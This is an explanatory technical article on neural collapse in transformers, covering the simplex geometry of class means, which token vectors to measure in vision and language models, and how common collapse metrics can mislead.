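# Neural collapse in transformers: whether token representations form a simplex, and what that means for separating classes

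## What is neural collapse, and which vectors in a transformer could show it?

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern near the output of neural networks that sort inputs into classes. After long training, the network's internal representations of each class gather at a single point, and the points for different classes spread out as evenly as possible. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described and named the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, which covers convolutional networks that classify images. These networks slide small filters across an image and end with one vector for the whole image. Transformers, the design behind today's large language models and many image models, have many vectors per input, so whether a transformer has collapsed depends on which vectors one examines. Researchers have made at least three different choices.

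### The pattern in a simple classifier

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The first, usually many layers deep, turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers h(x), called the input's representation. The second is a single linear layer with a weight vector w and an offset b for each class. The score of a class is the inner product of its w with h(x), plus its b, and the network outputs the class with the highest score. Geometrically, each input becomes a point, and the last layer divides the space of points into regions with flat boundaries.

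To classify the training images correctly, the points of a class only have to fall somewhere inside the right region. Papyan and colleagues found a far tidier arrangement, which they described in four parts:

- NC1, variability collapse. The representations of the training examples in one class draw together until they nearly coincide with the class mean, their average.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex. Measured from the overall centre, the class means come to have equal lengths, and every pair stands at the same angle, the widest that all pairs can share (for C classes its cosine is -1/(C-1)). The full name of this figure is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
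- NC3, self-duality. The weight vector of each class lines up with the mean of that class, so that weights and means form the same figure up to scale.
- NC4, nearest class centre. The last layer's choice becomes the same as picking the class whose mean lies closest.

With three classes the simplex is an equilateral triangle. If each training image is drawn as a red, green or blue dot according to its class, the three colours overlap around the middle early in training. As training continues, each colour shrinks to a tight cluster, and the clusters move to the corners of the triangle, 120 degrees apart as seen from the centre. Three weight vectors, one per class, point from the centre to the corners. The boundaries between classes run outwards halfway between these vectors, forming three equal wedges, and the network assigns a new image to the class with the nearest corner. Papyan and colleagues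 drew a similar picture from real measurements. They took a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, picked three classes at random, and plotted twenty images from each after 2, 16, 65 and 350 epochs (passes through the training data).

Papyan and colleagues proved that if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly, the best last layer for those representations must also satisfy NC3 and NC4, whether "best" means minimising squared error or leaving the widest margin between classes. NC4 follows from NC3 because of how distance relates to the inner product. When everything is measured from the centre, the squared distance from a point to a class mean equals the squared length of the point, minus twice the inner product of the point and the mean, plus the squared length of the mean. The first and last terms are the same for every class, since the means have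 equal lengths, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest inner product. Under NC3, that class also has the highest score. The proof does not explain why the points gather or why their means form a simplex.

### The 2020 experiments and the conditions behind them

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks from three convolutional families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard image datasets, ranging from MNIST's handwritten digits to ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs. They used most of these runs to choose a learning rate, keeping the run with the lowest final test error for each pairing of network and dataset.

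Papyan and colleagues trained their networks for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets, well into what they named the terminal phase of training. This phase begins once the network labels its training images correctly. The loss, which training minimises, can still fall after that, because the usual cross-entropy loss stays above zero as long as the network gives the right class a probability below one. In practice, they marked the start of the phase at 99.6% training accuracy for ImageNet and 99.9% for the rest, since some of the datasets contain wrong labels that a network may never fit.

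At chosen epochs they passed the training images through each network and computed how unequal the class means were in length, how unequal the angles between them were, how far those angles fell short of the widest possible, how far the weights stood from the means, and how large the spread within classes was relative to the spread between them. On test images they counted how often the last layer and the nearest-mean rule disagreed. All these quantities shrank as training went on, and the spread within classes kept shrinking after the terminal phase had begun. (Test accuracy mostly rose over the same stretch, which by itself does not show that the geometry caused the gain.)

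However, a falling curve is weaker evidence than a completed collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that in the 2020 plots, the spread within classes was about one ten-thousandth of the spread between classes on MNIST, but was still larger than the spread between classes on ImageNet. The original results therefore show near-complete collapse on easy data and a trend toward it on hard data, and it would be unfair to hold transformers to a stricter standard than the convolutional networks met.

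The experiments also used favourable data. Papyan and colleagues cut the unbalanced datasets down to the same number of images per class (5,000 for MNIST, 600 for ImageNet) and did not augment the images with altered copies. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which researchers expect the pattern. First, a representation of d numbers can have at most d+1 classes, because a simplex with C corners needs C-1 dimensions. Second, the classes must have equal numbers of examples. Third, the labels must be free of noise, so that identical or nearly identical inputs carry the same label. Fourth, training must continue past zero error towards zero loss. Only the first condition is a hard geometric limit that can be checked before training starts. If one of the others fails, partial collapse may still occur.

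### What a transformer computes

A transformer first cuts its input into pieces and turns each piece into a vector, called a token. In text, the pieces are words or parts of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts images into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, yields 196 tokens. In the smallest of the paper's three models, each token holds 768 numbers and keeps that size through all twelve layers. The network also adds information about each token's position, because the later steps would otherwise treat the tokens as an unordered set.

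Each layer has two steps. The first, attention, applies a learned linear transformation to all the tokens and gives each token a weighted average of the results. The weights are positive and sum to one. To compute them, the network derives a "query" vector from the receiving token and a "key" vector from every token, and a larger inner product between query and key gives a larger weight. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The second step is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately, with the same parameters at every position. Information moves between positions only through attention, as *An Introduction to Transformers* (Turner, 2023) explains.

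Each step computes an update and adds it to the token's existing vector. This is called a residual connection, and it lets a token carry much of its original content all the way to the last layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, placed residual connections around both steps and followed each with layer normalisation, which takes each token's vector separately, subtracts the mean of its numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and usually applies a learned scale and shift. Vision transformers instead normalise before each step, and once more at the end, on the vector that goes to the classifier.

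Two researchers can get quite different measurements from the same network if one extracts the "last-layer vector" just before that last normalisation and the other just after. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) describes a small vision transformer with 128 numbers per token, trained on MNIST from three random starting points. The typical length of the classifier's input was 12.67 and varied by only 1.0% between runs. Just before the normalisation, the typical length was 907 and varied by 15.5%. The lengths differ because normalisation first gives each vector's 128 numbers a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which makes its length √128, or about 11.3. The learned scale and shift account for the difference between 11.3 and 12.67. NC2 concerns the lengths of class means measured from the overall centre, which normalisation alone does not fix.

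A vision transformer's last layer outputs one vector per token, but the classifier takes only one vector per image. Many models, including the original vision transformer, therefore add a class token, which belongs to no patch. It starts from a learned value and collects information from the patches through attention, and only its final vector goes to the classifier. Other models use average pooling and give the classifier the mean of the final patch vectors. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the two methods work about equally well, and both remain in use. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) lists CeiT and T2T-ViT among the models with a class token, and Swin and CPVT among those that average.

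Language models predict the next token at every position from the final vector at that position, so they need neither device. A mask on the attention weights blocks each position from receiving information from later ones.

### Three candidates for collapse

A transformer therefore offers three sets of vectors to which someone could apply the definitions of NC1 to NC4.

| Vectors | Number per input | Label | Does the loss depend on each vector directly? |
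|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's input (final class token, or the average) | One | Class of the image | Yes |
| All final tokens of an image | One per patch, often about 200 | Class of the image, copied to every token | No with a class token; only through the average with pooling |
| Final vectors of a language model | One per text position | The next token | Yes |

The classifier's input is the direct counterpart of h(x), and the four definitions apply to it unchanged. In their theory of vision transformers, *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) take the prediction from the last patch, compute the collapse measures on that patch alone, and call the movement of the other patches "irrelevant". The same choice suits a text classifier that gives one label to a whole document, such as a film review. The limit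 on the number of classes already matters for the smallest of the original vision transformers. It has 768 numbers per token, which leaves room for a simplex of at most 769 classes, so it cannot form an exact one on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, however long it trains. The next size up has 1,024 numbers per token, which is enough for all 1,000 classes.

Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, treat every token in an image as an example of the image's class. Collapse in this sense is a much stronger property, because all tokens from all images of a class must become the same vector, even a patch of grass and a patch of the dog standing on it in the same image.

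Training on the usual loss does not directly require that. In a model with a class token, the loss depends on the final class token and the last layer's weights, but not on the final patch vectors. If a model's final class tokens sit exactly at the corners of a simplex and all its final patch vectors are replaced with random numbers, the scores, loss and accuracy stay the same. Measuring collapse on the classifier's input would then give a perfect result, while measuring it on all tokens would show almost no class structure, because patches outnumber the class token by 196 to one. Average pooling leaves nearly as much freedom, because the prediction depends only on the mean of the patch vectors. Moving one patch vector in some direction and another by the same amount in the opposite direction does not change that mean.

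This argument covers only the vectors that leave the last layer. The vectors that enter it do affect the loss, since the class token attends to them. All tokens also pass through the same weights, so an update that adds class information to the class token may well add it to the patch tokens too. Several groups have run experiments to see how far this happens.

*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that a single final patch token, used in place of the class token, classified 75.75% of the validation images correctly on average. The paper attributes this to the last layer acting much like average pooling, mixing the tokens until they all contain roughly the same information. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, ran a similar test on seven vision transformers. They applied the last layer's weights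 to every final image token and counted how often the correct class ranked first. The share was 60.73% in a standard model with large patches, 90.35% in a model adapted to CIFAR-100, and lowest, at 52.09%, in the one model trained with average pooling. We would expect a low figure there if pooling constrains only the mean of the tokens, but one model is not enough to confirm this.

Such figures show that class information reaches the patches, but they do not show collapse, because a vector can lie anywhere in the correct wedge, far from the corner, and still produce the right answer. Other measurements suggest that the patches keep their differences. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared final tokens with the patches of the original image and found that each token still resembled its own location most. The effect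 was weaker in models trained with average pooling, so the choice of classifier input also affects tokens that the classifier never receives. Zhang and Papyan trained a standard vision transformer that classified 95.35% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but when they projected its tokens onto the two directions of greatest variation, the ten classes showed no clear structure. The other 766 directions may contain structure that this projection misses, and the training recipe blended pairs of images together with their labels, which breaks the clean-label condition. Even so, the result shows that a model can classify well while its tokens, taken together, look nothing like a simplex. It does not show whether the classifier's own input had collapsed.

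In the model Vilas and colleagues studied, the patches built up class information from one another. When attention between different image tokens was switched off, the share of tokens for which the correct class ranked first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. Switching off attention from the image tokens to the class token changed nothing. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, found that the class token strongly affects certain background patches in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. These patches gave up to 40% of their attention to the class token in the middle layers, and a few layers later their vectors became extremely long. When Ma and colleagues blocked this attention, the average length of those vectors dropped from 523 to 124. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the ranking of classes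 in a model trained with labels, while the second concerns the length of a few unusual vectors in DINOv2.

Patch tokens are a mixed population, and a few outliers can dominate any average of squared distances used to measure collapse. The class token is a different kind of vector. According to *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026), the normalisation before attention brings its similarity to the patch tokens close to zero. Pooling the class token and the patches into one measurement therefore mixes two kinds of vector that the network separates.

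In language models, the loss depends directly on the final vector at every position. The class of a position is the token that comes next, so every token in the vocabulary is a class. Zhang and Papyan point out that full collapse would merge the tokens of one image, because they share a label, but would require the vectors within one text to move apart, because their labels mostly differ.

Next-token prediction meets none of the four conditions for collapse, as Wu and Papyan show with TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. The vocabulary has 29,233 classes, far more than the 64 to 1,024 numbers their models use to represent each token. The classes are badly unbalanced, averaging about 16,000 examples with a standard deviation twice as large. Language models usually train for only a few epochs and stop far from zero error. The labels are also ambiguous,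 because the same text can be followed by different tokens. Over half of the sequences open with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three quarters of those.

The ambiguity can make exact collapse impossible, because the final vector at a given position depends only on the text so far. Identical openings produce identical vectors, whatever comes next. The vector after "Once upon a time" belongs to the class "comma" in some stories and to other classes in the rest, and it cannot equal two class means unless those means coincide. Súkeník and colleagues therefore restrict their proof of collapse to data in which the context determines the label, and state that collapse should not be expected when one context has several continuations.

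## Why does a simplex keep classes as far apart as possible?

Of all the ways to place C vectors of a fixed length, the simplex keeps the closest pair farthest apart. The proof takes a few lines and uses only the fact that a squared length cannot be negative. The result matters less for a classifier as the number of classes grows. With three classes, the simplex separates the vectors clearly better than other regular arrangements, but with a thousand it is almost the same as a set of perpendicular vectors.

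### The formula and the proof

To build a simplex, start with C vectors, each with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Subtract their average, which has 1/C in every position, and multiply the results by √(C/(C-1)) to bring each one back to length one. As a matrix with one corner per column, this is the definition that Papyan and colleagues give:

M = √(C/(C-1)) · (I − (1/C)·11ᵀ)

Here I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a matrix filled with ones. Rotating or resizing the figure leaves it a simplex. For three classes the corners are (2, -1, -1), (-1, 2, -1) and (-1, -1, 2), each divided by √6. The inner product of any two is -3/6, or -0.5, which is the cosine of 120 degrees.

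To see that nothing does better, take any C vectors of length one and add them up. The squared length of the sum equals the sum of all their inner products. Each vector contributes 1 with itself, which makes C, and the C(C-1) ordered pairs contribute their cosines. Since the total cannot be negative,

C + C(C-1) × (average cosine) ≥ 0, so average cosine ≥ -1/(C-1).

The largest cosine is at least as large as the average, so the closest pair in any arrangement has a cosine of at least -1/(C-1). An arrangement reaches this limit only if its largest cosine equals its average, which makes all the cosines equal. The vectors must also sum to zero. These properties define the simplex, and Papyan and colleagues show that all arrangements reaching the limit are the same up to rotation or reflection.

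Shortening some of the vectors does not help either. The squared distances between all pairs add up to C times the sum of the squared lengths, minus the squared length of the vectors' sum. If no vector is longer than one, this total is at most C². The simplex reaches C² and divides it equally among the pairs, so no arrangement with shorter vectors can keep its closest pair farther apart.

A simplex with C corners needs C-1 dimensions. The corners sum to zero, so the last one is determined by the others, and C-1 dimensions are enough. Fewer dimensions are not enough, because the corners satisfy no other linear relation. If a weighted sum of the corners is zero, taking its inner product with each corner shows that all the weights must be equal.

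### How much distance the simplex gains

The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so any two vertices of the simplex are √(2C/(C-1)) apart. The last column of the table gives the chance of confusing two classes at a fixed noise level, which the next part explains.

| Arrangement | Cosine | Angle | Distance | Confusion of a pair at noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
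| Simplex, 3 classes | -0.5 | 120° | 1.73 | 0.19% |
| Simplex, 10 classes | -0.111 | 96.4° | 1.49 | 0.65% |
| Simplex, 1,000 classes | -0.001 | 90.06° | 1.4149 | 0.92% |
| Perpendicular vectors | 0 | 90° | 1.4142 | 0.92% |

With ten classes, the simplex puts each pair about 5% farther apart than perpendicular vectors would. With a thousand, the gain is 0.05%.

A simplex is similar to a set of perpendicular vectors of equal length because it can be built from them by subtracting their average, which does not change the distances between them. Perpendicular class means of equal length therefore form an exact simplex when measured from their overall centre, as NC2 requires. They get less separation from the same length only because part of each vector is a component that all classes share, and this component shrinks as classes are added.

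Random vectors in high dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the angles between a thousand random weight vectors are already close to the simplex angle on average, though the closest of their half a million pairs would still have a cosine of around 0.15. In *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and found that the last layer's weights were close to the best possible value on their measure of even spacing from the start of training. With many classes, a small average deviation from the simplex angle is therefore weak evidence that training produced the spacing.

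### From distance to errors

Suppose each representation is its class mean plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation s in every direction. A classifier that picks the nearest mean mistakes class A for class B when the noise along the line from A to B exceeds half the distance D between the means. The probability of this is Q(D/(2s)), where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Papyan and colleagues show that no other rule can make the more likely of the two errors, mistaking A for B or B for A, less likely than this.

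With ten classes in a simplex and noise s = 0.3, D/2s is 2.48 and the chance of confusing a given pair is about 0.65%. If two classes are badly placed, with a cosine of 0.5, the distance between them is 1 and the chance rises to about 4.8%. Moving that pair to simplex positions would lower its chance of confusion to about 0.65%, but halving the noise to 0.15 without moving the pair would lower it to 0.04%. For a pair already in simplex positions, halving the noise lowers the chance to about three in ten million. Reducing the spread within classes can therefore prevent more errors than perfecting the angles, and it is the main way to reduce errors when there are many classes, because improving the angles then helps very little.

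With more classes, there are also more wrong classes that each example could be mistaken for. Adding up the chances of each mistake gives an upper limit on the total error. To guarantee a total below 1%, the noise can be at most about 0.24 for ten classes in a simplex, but only about 0.165 for a thousand. The distances between classes are nearly the same in both cases, so the stricter requirement comes mostly from having 999 wrong classes instead of nine.

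Noise can cause confusion between classes only in the directions that connect class means. In a representation of 768 numbers, noise of 0.3 in every direction puts a typical example 8.3 units from its own class mean, more than five times the distance between two corners of a ten-class simplex. The chance of confusing a pair is still only 0.65%, because almost all of that displacement lies outside the nine dimensions of the simplex. Displacement outside the simplex adds the same amount to the squared distance to every mean, so it does not change which mean is nearest. A network can therefore have a large total within-class variance and still separate its classes well.

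Papyan and colleagues used the same noise model to prove that a simplex is the best arrangement for avoiding errors as the noise shrinks to zero. In that limit, the closest pair of classes accounts for nearly all errors, and the logarithm of the error rate behaves like -D²/(8s²), where D is the distance between that pair. Only a simplex makes D as large as possible. The proof does not rank arrangements at larger noise levels, and it assumes equal noise in all directions. If two classes lie close together but scatter mainly at right angles to the line between them, a classifier may separate them more easily than two distant classes that scatter mainly along the line between them.

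### Separable classes and maximally separated classes

Classes are linearly separable if some linear rule labels every training example correctly. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) define this through margins in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*: on each training example, the right class must score higher than every other class by some positive amount, however small. Maximal separation is a much stronger property because it requires the closest pair of classes to be as far apart as the space allows. For collapsed classes whose weights equal their means, all of length one, the margin between two classes is 1 minus the cosine between their means. With three classes, every pair in a simplex has a margin of 1.5, while a pair at cosine 0.5 has a margin of 0.5.

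Even a loss close to zero does not guarantee a simplex. Beggas (2026), in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification*, gives an example with three classes, whose scores are t times (2, 0, -2), (-2, 2, 0) and (-2, 0, 2). In each case the right class has the highest score, and as t grows, the loss falls towards zero. Yet the cosines between the three score vectors stay at -0.5, -1 and 0.5. If a network's representations equalled these scores, its second and third classes would be the badly placed pair from the noise calculation, with a 4.8% chance of confusion at noise 0.3 once the vectors are scaled to length one. Such a network would have perfect training accuracy and nearly zero loss, but one pair of classes would be much more fragile than the others. (A penalty on large weights and representations can exclude such solutions: Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural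 Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, prove that in a simplified model with this penalty, only simplexes minimise the loss.)

The scores can be symmetric while the representations are not. Stretching the representations along one direction and shrinking the weights along that direction by the same factor leaves every score unchanged. In a three-class example, Beggas doubles one axis of the representations and halves the other, with the opposite changes to the weights. The three class vectors start with equal length (0.82), but afterward two have length 1.43 and one has length 0.41. Accuracy, loss and predicted probabilities stay the same. Measurements of NC2 therefore have to use the representations themselves, because the network's outputs do not determine their shape.

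Averages can also make classes look well separated when some of them coincide. Liu and colleagues describe ten equally large classes on a sphere, five collapsed at the north pole and five at the south pole. The within-class variance is zero and the between-class variance is as large as it can be. The average cosine between classes is exactly -1/9, the value for a ten-class simplex, because any ten unit vectors that sum to zero have that average. But no classifier can tell apart the five classes at one pole, so accuracy cannot exceed 20%. Recognising a simplex therefore requires checking the closest pair of classes, or how much the cosines vary from pair to pair.

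### When classes outnumber dimensions

With more than d+1 classes in d dimensions, a simplex does not fit. The loss of separation depends on how far the number of classes exceeds this limit. Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, study the range from d+2 to 2d classes. By a known theorem, the closest pair in this range can be at most 90 degrees apart. The positive and negative directions of the coordinate axes achieve this, since any two are either perpendicular or opposite.

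The smallest of the original vision transformers, with 768 numbers per token, falls in this range on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its class means could still all lie at least 1.4142 apart, compared with 1.4149 in a simplex, so the missing dimensions reduce the distance by 0.05%. Failing to form an exact simplex is therefore no reason to expect lower accuracy from this model.

Putting ten classes in two dimensions reduces their separation far more. The best arrangement spaces the ten points evenly around a circle, with neighbours 0.62 apart. At noise 0.3, the chance of confusing two neighbours is about 15%.

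The best arrangement also stops being unique. Six classes in four dimensions can form two triangles in perpendicular planes, or a tetrahedron and a pair of opposite points. In both cases, the closest classes are 90 degrees apart. According to Alcala and colleagues, which arrangement has the lower cross-entropy loss depends on the temperature, a number by which the network divides its scores before turning them into probabilities. The tetrahedron and pair have the lower loss at low temperatures, and the two triangles have the lower loss at high temperatures.

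Researchers have proposed several general targets for this situation, and the targets do not always agree. Liu and colleagues propose hyperspherical uniformity. They measure the class means from the overall centre, scale them to length one, and treat them as charges on a sphere that repel each other. Each pair of means adds to the total energy, and closer pairs add more. The means are hyperspherically uniform when this total is as low as possible. If the space has room for a simplex, the lowest-energy arrangement is the simplex. With exactly 2d classes in d dimensions, it is the full set of positive and negative axes, and as the number of classes grows without limit, the points cover the sphere evenly. Between these cases, the lowest-energy arrangement generally has no simple shape.

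In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) use a different target, which they call a softmax code. It maximises the smallest distance between any class vector and the convex hull of the others (the set of all their weighted averages). This suits linear classifiers, because a linear rule can separate a point from others only if the point lies outside their hull. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that a softmax code always coincides with the arrangement whose closest pair of vectors is farthest apart. They prove this for two dimensions and wherever a simplex fits, and Alcala and colleagues extend the proof to up to 2d classes in d dimensions.

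Gao and colleagues instead use Grassmannian frames, a concept from signal processing, which they define as sets of vectors whose largest absolute cosine between any pair is as small as possible. This is a poor criterion for separating classes because it penalizes opposite vectors as much as identical ones. For four classes in a plane, the best arrangement is a square, but the opposite corners of a square have a cosine with an absolute value of 1, the largest possible. Their theorem about training uses the signed cosine, so it describes the right target despite the term "Grassmannian frame".

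Small experiments support the general idea. Liu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with two numbers per representation. The class means for the ten digits spread evenly around a circle, with an average energy close to the theoretical minimum. Jiang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 with ten numbers per representation, keeping all weights and representations at length one. At low temperatures, the spread within classes shrank towards zero and the weights approached a softmax code. However, they report that networks trained with weight decay, the usual penalty on large parameters, do not produce equal lengths and even spacing when the number of classes is relatively large. Hyperspherical uniformity is therefore a reasonable standard of comparison for models with many classes, such as language models with their large vocabularies, but ordinary training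 may not produce it.

### When classes differ in size

The simplex is the natural target only when all classes have the same number of examples. For classes of unequal size, *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) introduced the SELI (simplex-encoded-labels interpolation) geometry. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) describes it using a table with a row for each class and a column for each training example. Each entry is 1 − 1/C if the example belongs to the class and −1/C otherwise, where C is the number of classes. In the SELI geometry, the network's scores reproduce this table.

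The vectors behind the scores come from factoring the table as UΣVᵀ by singular value decomposition. U and V contain perpendicular directions, and Σ lists the strength of each. If the strengths are shared equally between the last layer's weights and the representations, the inner products between weights are UΣUᵀ and those between representations are VΣVᵀ. When all classes are the same size, the strengths are equal and both sets of vectors form a simplex.

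Take four classes, two of which have nine times as many examples as the other two. The recipe gives these cosines:

| Pair of classes | Between representations | Between weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both large | -0.20 | -0.46 |
| One large, one small | -0.27 | -0.38 |
| Both small | -0.63 | 0.06 |
| Any pair, if all sizes were equal | -0.33 | -0.33 |

The weights of the two small classes move towards each other while their representations move apart, so the weights and class means no longer form the same shape. This fits earlier work. According to the summary in *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry* (2026), when classes are unbalanced, the examples of a class often still gather at one point (NC1), but the class means may not form a simplex (NC2) and the weights may not match the means (NC3). In extreme cases the weights of the small classes merge, which is called minority collapse.

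SELI also has limits as a benchmark. Thrampoulidis and colleagues caution that networks converge to it less well as the imbalance grows, and that when some classes are small, the strength of the penalty on large parameters changes the geometry. *Structure Before Collapse* notes that researchers have tested SELI on images with one group of large classes and one group of small ones, and uses it elsewhere only as the best available approximation.

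### What equal distances leave out

A simplex puts every pair of classes at the same distance, so "cat" is as far from "dog" as from "truck". If a network has collapsed completely, its last-layer vector for a training image of a cat identifies only the class. All the wrong classes get equal scores, so the output doesn't show that a cat resembles a dog more than a truck.

When representations have too few dimensions for a simplex, some classes have to be closer together than others, and which ones are closer can affect accuracy. Jiang and colleagues trained a network with two-dimensional representations on four CIFAR-10 classes: automobile, cat, dog and truck. The best arrangement is a square, and there are three ways to assign the classes to its corners, depending on which class is opposite "cat". In all five runs of ordinary training, cat and dog ended up next to each other. Jiang and colleagues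 then fixed the weights to each assignment in turn. Test accuracy was 89.95% with cat and dog at opposite corners, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two assignments.

Putting cat opposite dog also puts automobile opposite truck, so this assignment separates two pairs of similar classes. The experiment shows that similarity between classes can help a classifier when there are too few dimensions to keep all the classes equally far apart. It does not show that a simplex would lower accuracy, because in three dimensions all four classes could be equally far apart, without placing similar classes farther apart than unrelated ones.

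## How is collapse measured on tokens, and which measurements mislead?

Each of the four parts of neural collapse has at least one numerical measure, and nearly all of these measures equal zero when collapse is complete. In real networks they only get close to zero, so a reader has to know which arrangements can produce a small value. Some published measures are small for almost any set of vectors, and others shrink when the representations just grow longer.

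### The formulas

The measures use the means and variances of the representations. The mean of all representations with label c is μ_c, the mean of the C class means is μ, and m_c = μ_c − μ is the centred class mean. The covariance matrix Σ_W describes how representations vary around their own class means in every direction, and Σ_B describes how the class means vary around μ. The trace of either matrix, written tr, is the total variance over all directions, and σ_c² is the total variance of class c alone. The matrix W contains the last layer's weight vectors, and M contains the centred class means. Double bars denote length, which for a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

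| Part | Measure | Formula | What zero means |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC1 | Trace ratio | tr(Σ_W) / tr(Σ_B) | Every representation equals its class mean |
| NC1 | Pseudoinverse ratio | tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C | No spread in the directions where class means differ |
| NC1 | Class-distance normalised variance (CDNV) | Average over pairs of (σ_a² + σ_b²) / (2‖μ_a − μ_b‖²) | No spread in any class |
| NC2 | Variation of norms | Standard deviation of the lengths ‖m_c‖, divided by their mean | All class means have equal length |
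| NC2 | Deviation of cosines | Average absolute value of cos(m_a, m_b) + 1/(C−1) | Every pair stands at the simplex angle |
| NC3 | Distance from weights to means | ‖W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖‖² | Weights and means are the same figure up to scale |
| NC4 | Disagreement | Share of examples for which the highest score and the nearest class mean give different classes | The two rules always agree |

### Spread within classes

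The three NC1 measures can rank the same networks differently. The trace ratio includes spread in all directions. The pseudoinverse ratio divides the spread in each direction by the variance of the class means in that direction, and leaves out directions where the class means do not differ at all. CDNV compares classes two at a time.

The next table starts from the ten-class simplex in the earlier noise calculation, with class means of length one, 768 numbers per representation and noise of 0.3 in every direction. The second row confines the noise to the nine dimensions of the simplex. The third puts five classes at each pole of a sphere, the arrangement that Liu and colleagues used as a warning.

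| Case | Trace ratio | Pseudoinverse ratio | CDNV | Confusion of the closest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, noise in all 768 directions | 69 | 0.73 | 31 | 0.65% |
| Simplex, noise in nine dimensions only | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.65% |
| Five classes at each pole, noise in all directions | 69 | 0.009 | Infinite | 50% |

The first two cases produce the same errors, but their trace ratios differ by a factor of 85. The pseudoinverse ratio is the better guide there because it excludes noise that cannot cause confusion. In the third case, however, it gives the best score to the worst arrangement, because the class means differ in only one direction and the formula ignores all other directions. If the means at a pole differ very slightly, the ratio can instead become enormous, because it divides by a variance close to zero. CDNV detects the merged classes because the distance between their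 means is zero.

For their language models, Wu and Papyan divided each pair's CDNV by the squared distance between the class means a second time, to give more weight to pairs that are easily confused. This makes the measure depend on scale. Doubling every representation leaves the standard CDNV unchanged but cuts the modified one to a quarter, although the classes are no easier to tell apart. Wu and Papyan also found that class means grow longer in wider models and with more training, so this growth alone could account for part of any fall in the modified measure.

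*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same work, which used the modified CDNV and reported a 145-fold improvement from the smallest to the largest Pythia language models. A factor of 64 in that improvement came from the width of the representations, which rises from 512 to 4,096 numbers. With the standard CDNV, the larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

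### Splitting the variance of tokens

If every token of an image counts as an example of the image's class, NC1 mixes two kinds of spread. The tokens of one image differ from each other, and images of the same class differ from each other. Zhang and Papyan separate the two by computing a mean for each image as well as for each class:

total variance = between-class + within-class + within-sequence

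The between-class part is the average squared distance from class means to the overall mean. The within-class part is the average squared distance from image means to their class mean, and the within-sequence part is the average squared distance from tokens to their image's mean. "Within-class" is narrower here than in the NC1 formulas, where it covers all the spread of tokens around their class mean. The three parts add up exactly to the total spread because deviations from a mean average to zero, so the cross terms cancel when the squares are expanded.

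A small example has two classes, two images per class and two tokens per image, each token being a single number.

| Image | Tokens | Image mean | Class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 7, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Cat 2 | 5, -1 | 2 | 3 |
| Dog 1 | -7, -1 | -4 | -3 |
| Dog 2 | -5, 1 | -2 | -3 |

Every token is 3 away from its image mean, so the within-sequence variance is 9. Every image mean is 1 away from its class mean, so the within-class variance is 1. The between-class variance is 9. The total is 19, which equals the average of the squares of the eight tokens.

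The trace ratio is (9 + 1)/9, or 1.11, when measured on all tokens. It is 1/9, or 0.11, when measured on the image means, which are what a classifier with average pooling receives. Both values are correct for the same network. The sign of the image mean classifies all four images correctly, but the sign of a single token is wrong for two of the eight tokens.

This difference does not affect NC2 or NC3, because the class mean is 3 or -3 whether one averages over tokens or over image means, as long as every image has the same number of tokens. Zhang and Papyan compute both measures from class means averaged over all tokens, so their NC2 can be small even when tokens scatter widely within each image. In a model with a class token, these averages also come almost entirely from patch vectors that the classifier never receives.

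Zhang and Papyan report each part as a share of the total, which makes the numbers independent of scale. However, a part's share can rise even when the part itself doesn't change. If the two tokens of each image in the example moved to their image mean, the between-class share would rise from 47% to 90%, but no class mean or image mean would move, so a classifier that pools its tokens would gain nothing. To judge whether whole images have become easier to separate, one has to compare the between-class part with the within-class part and leave out the third part.

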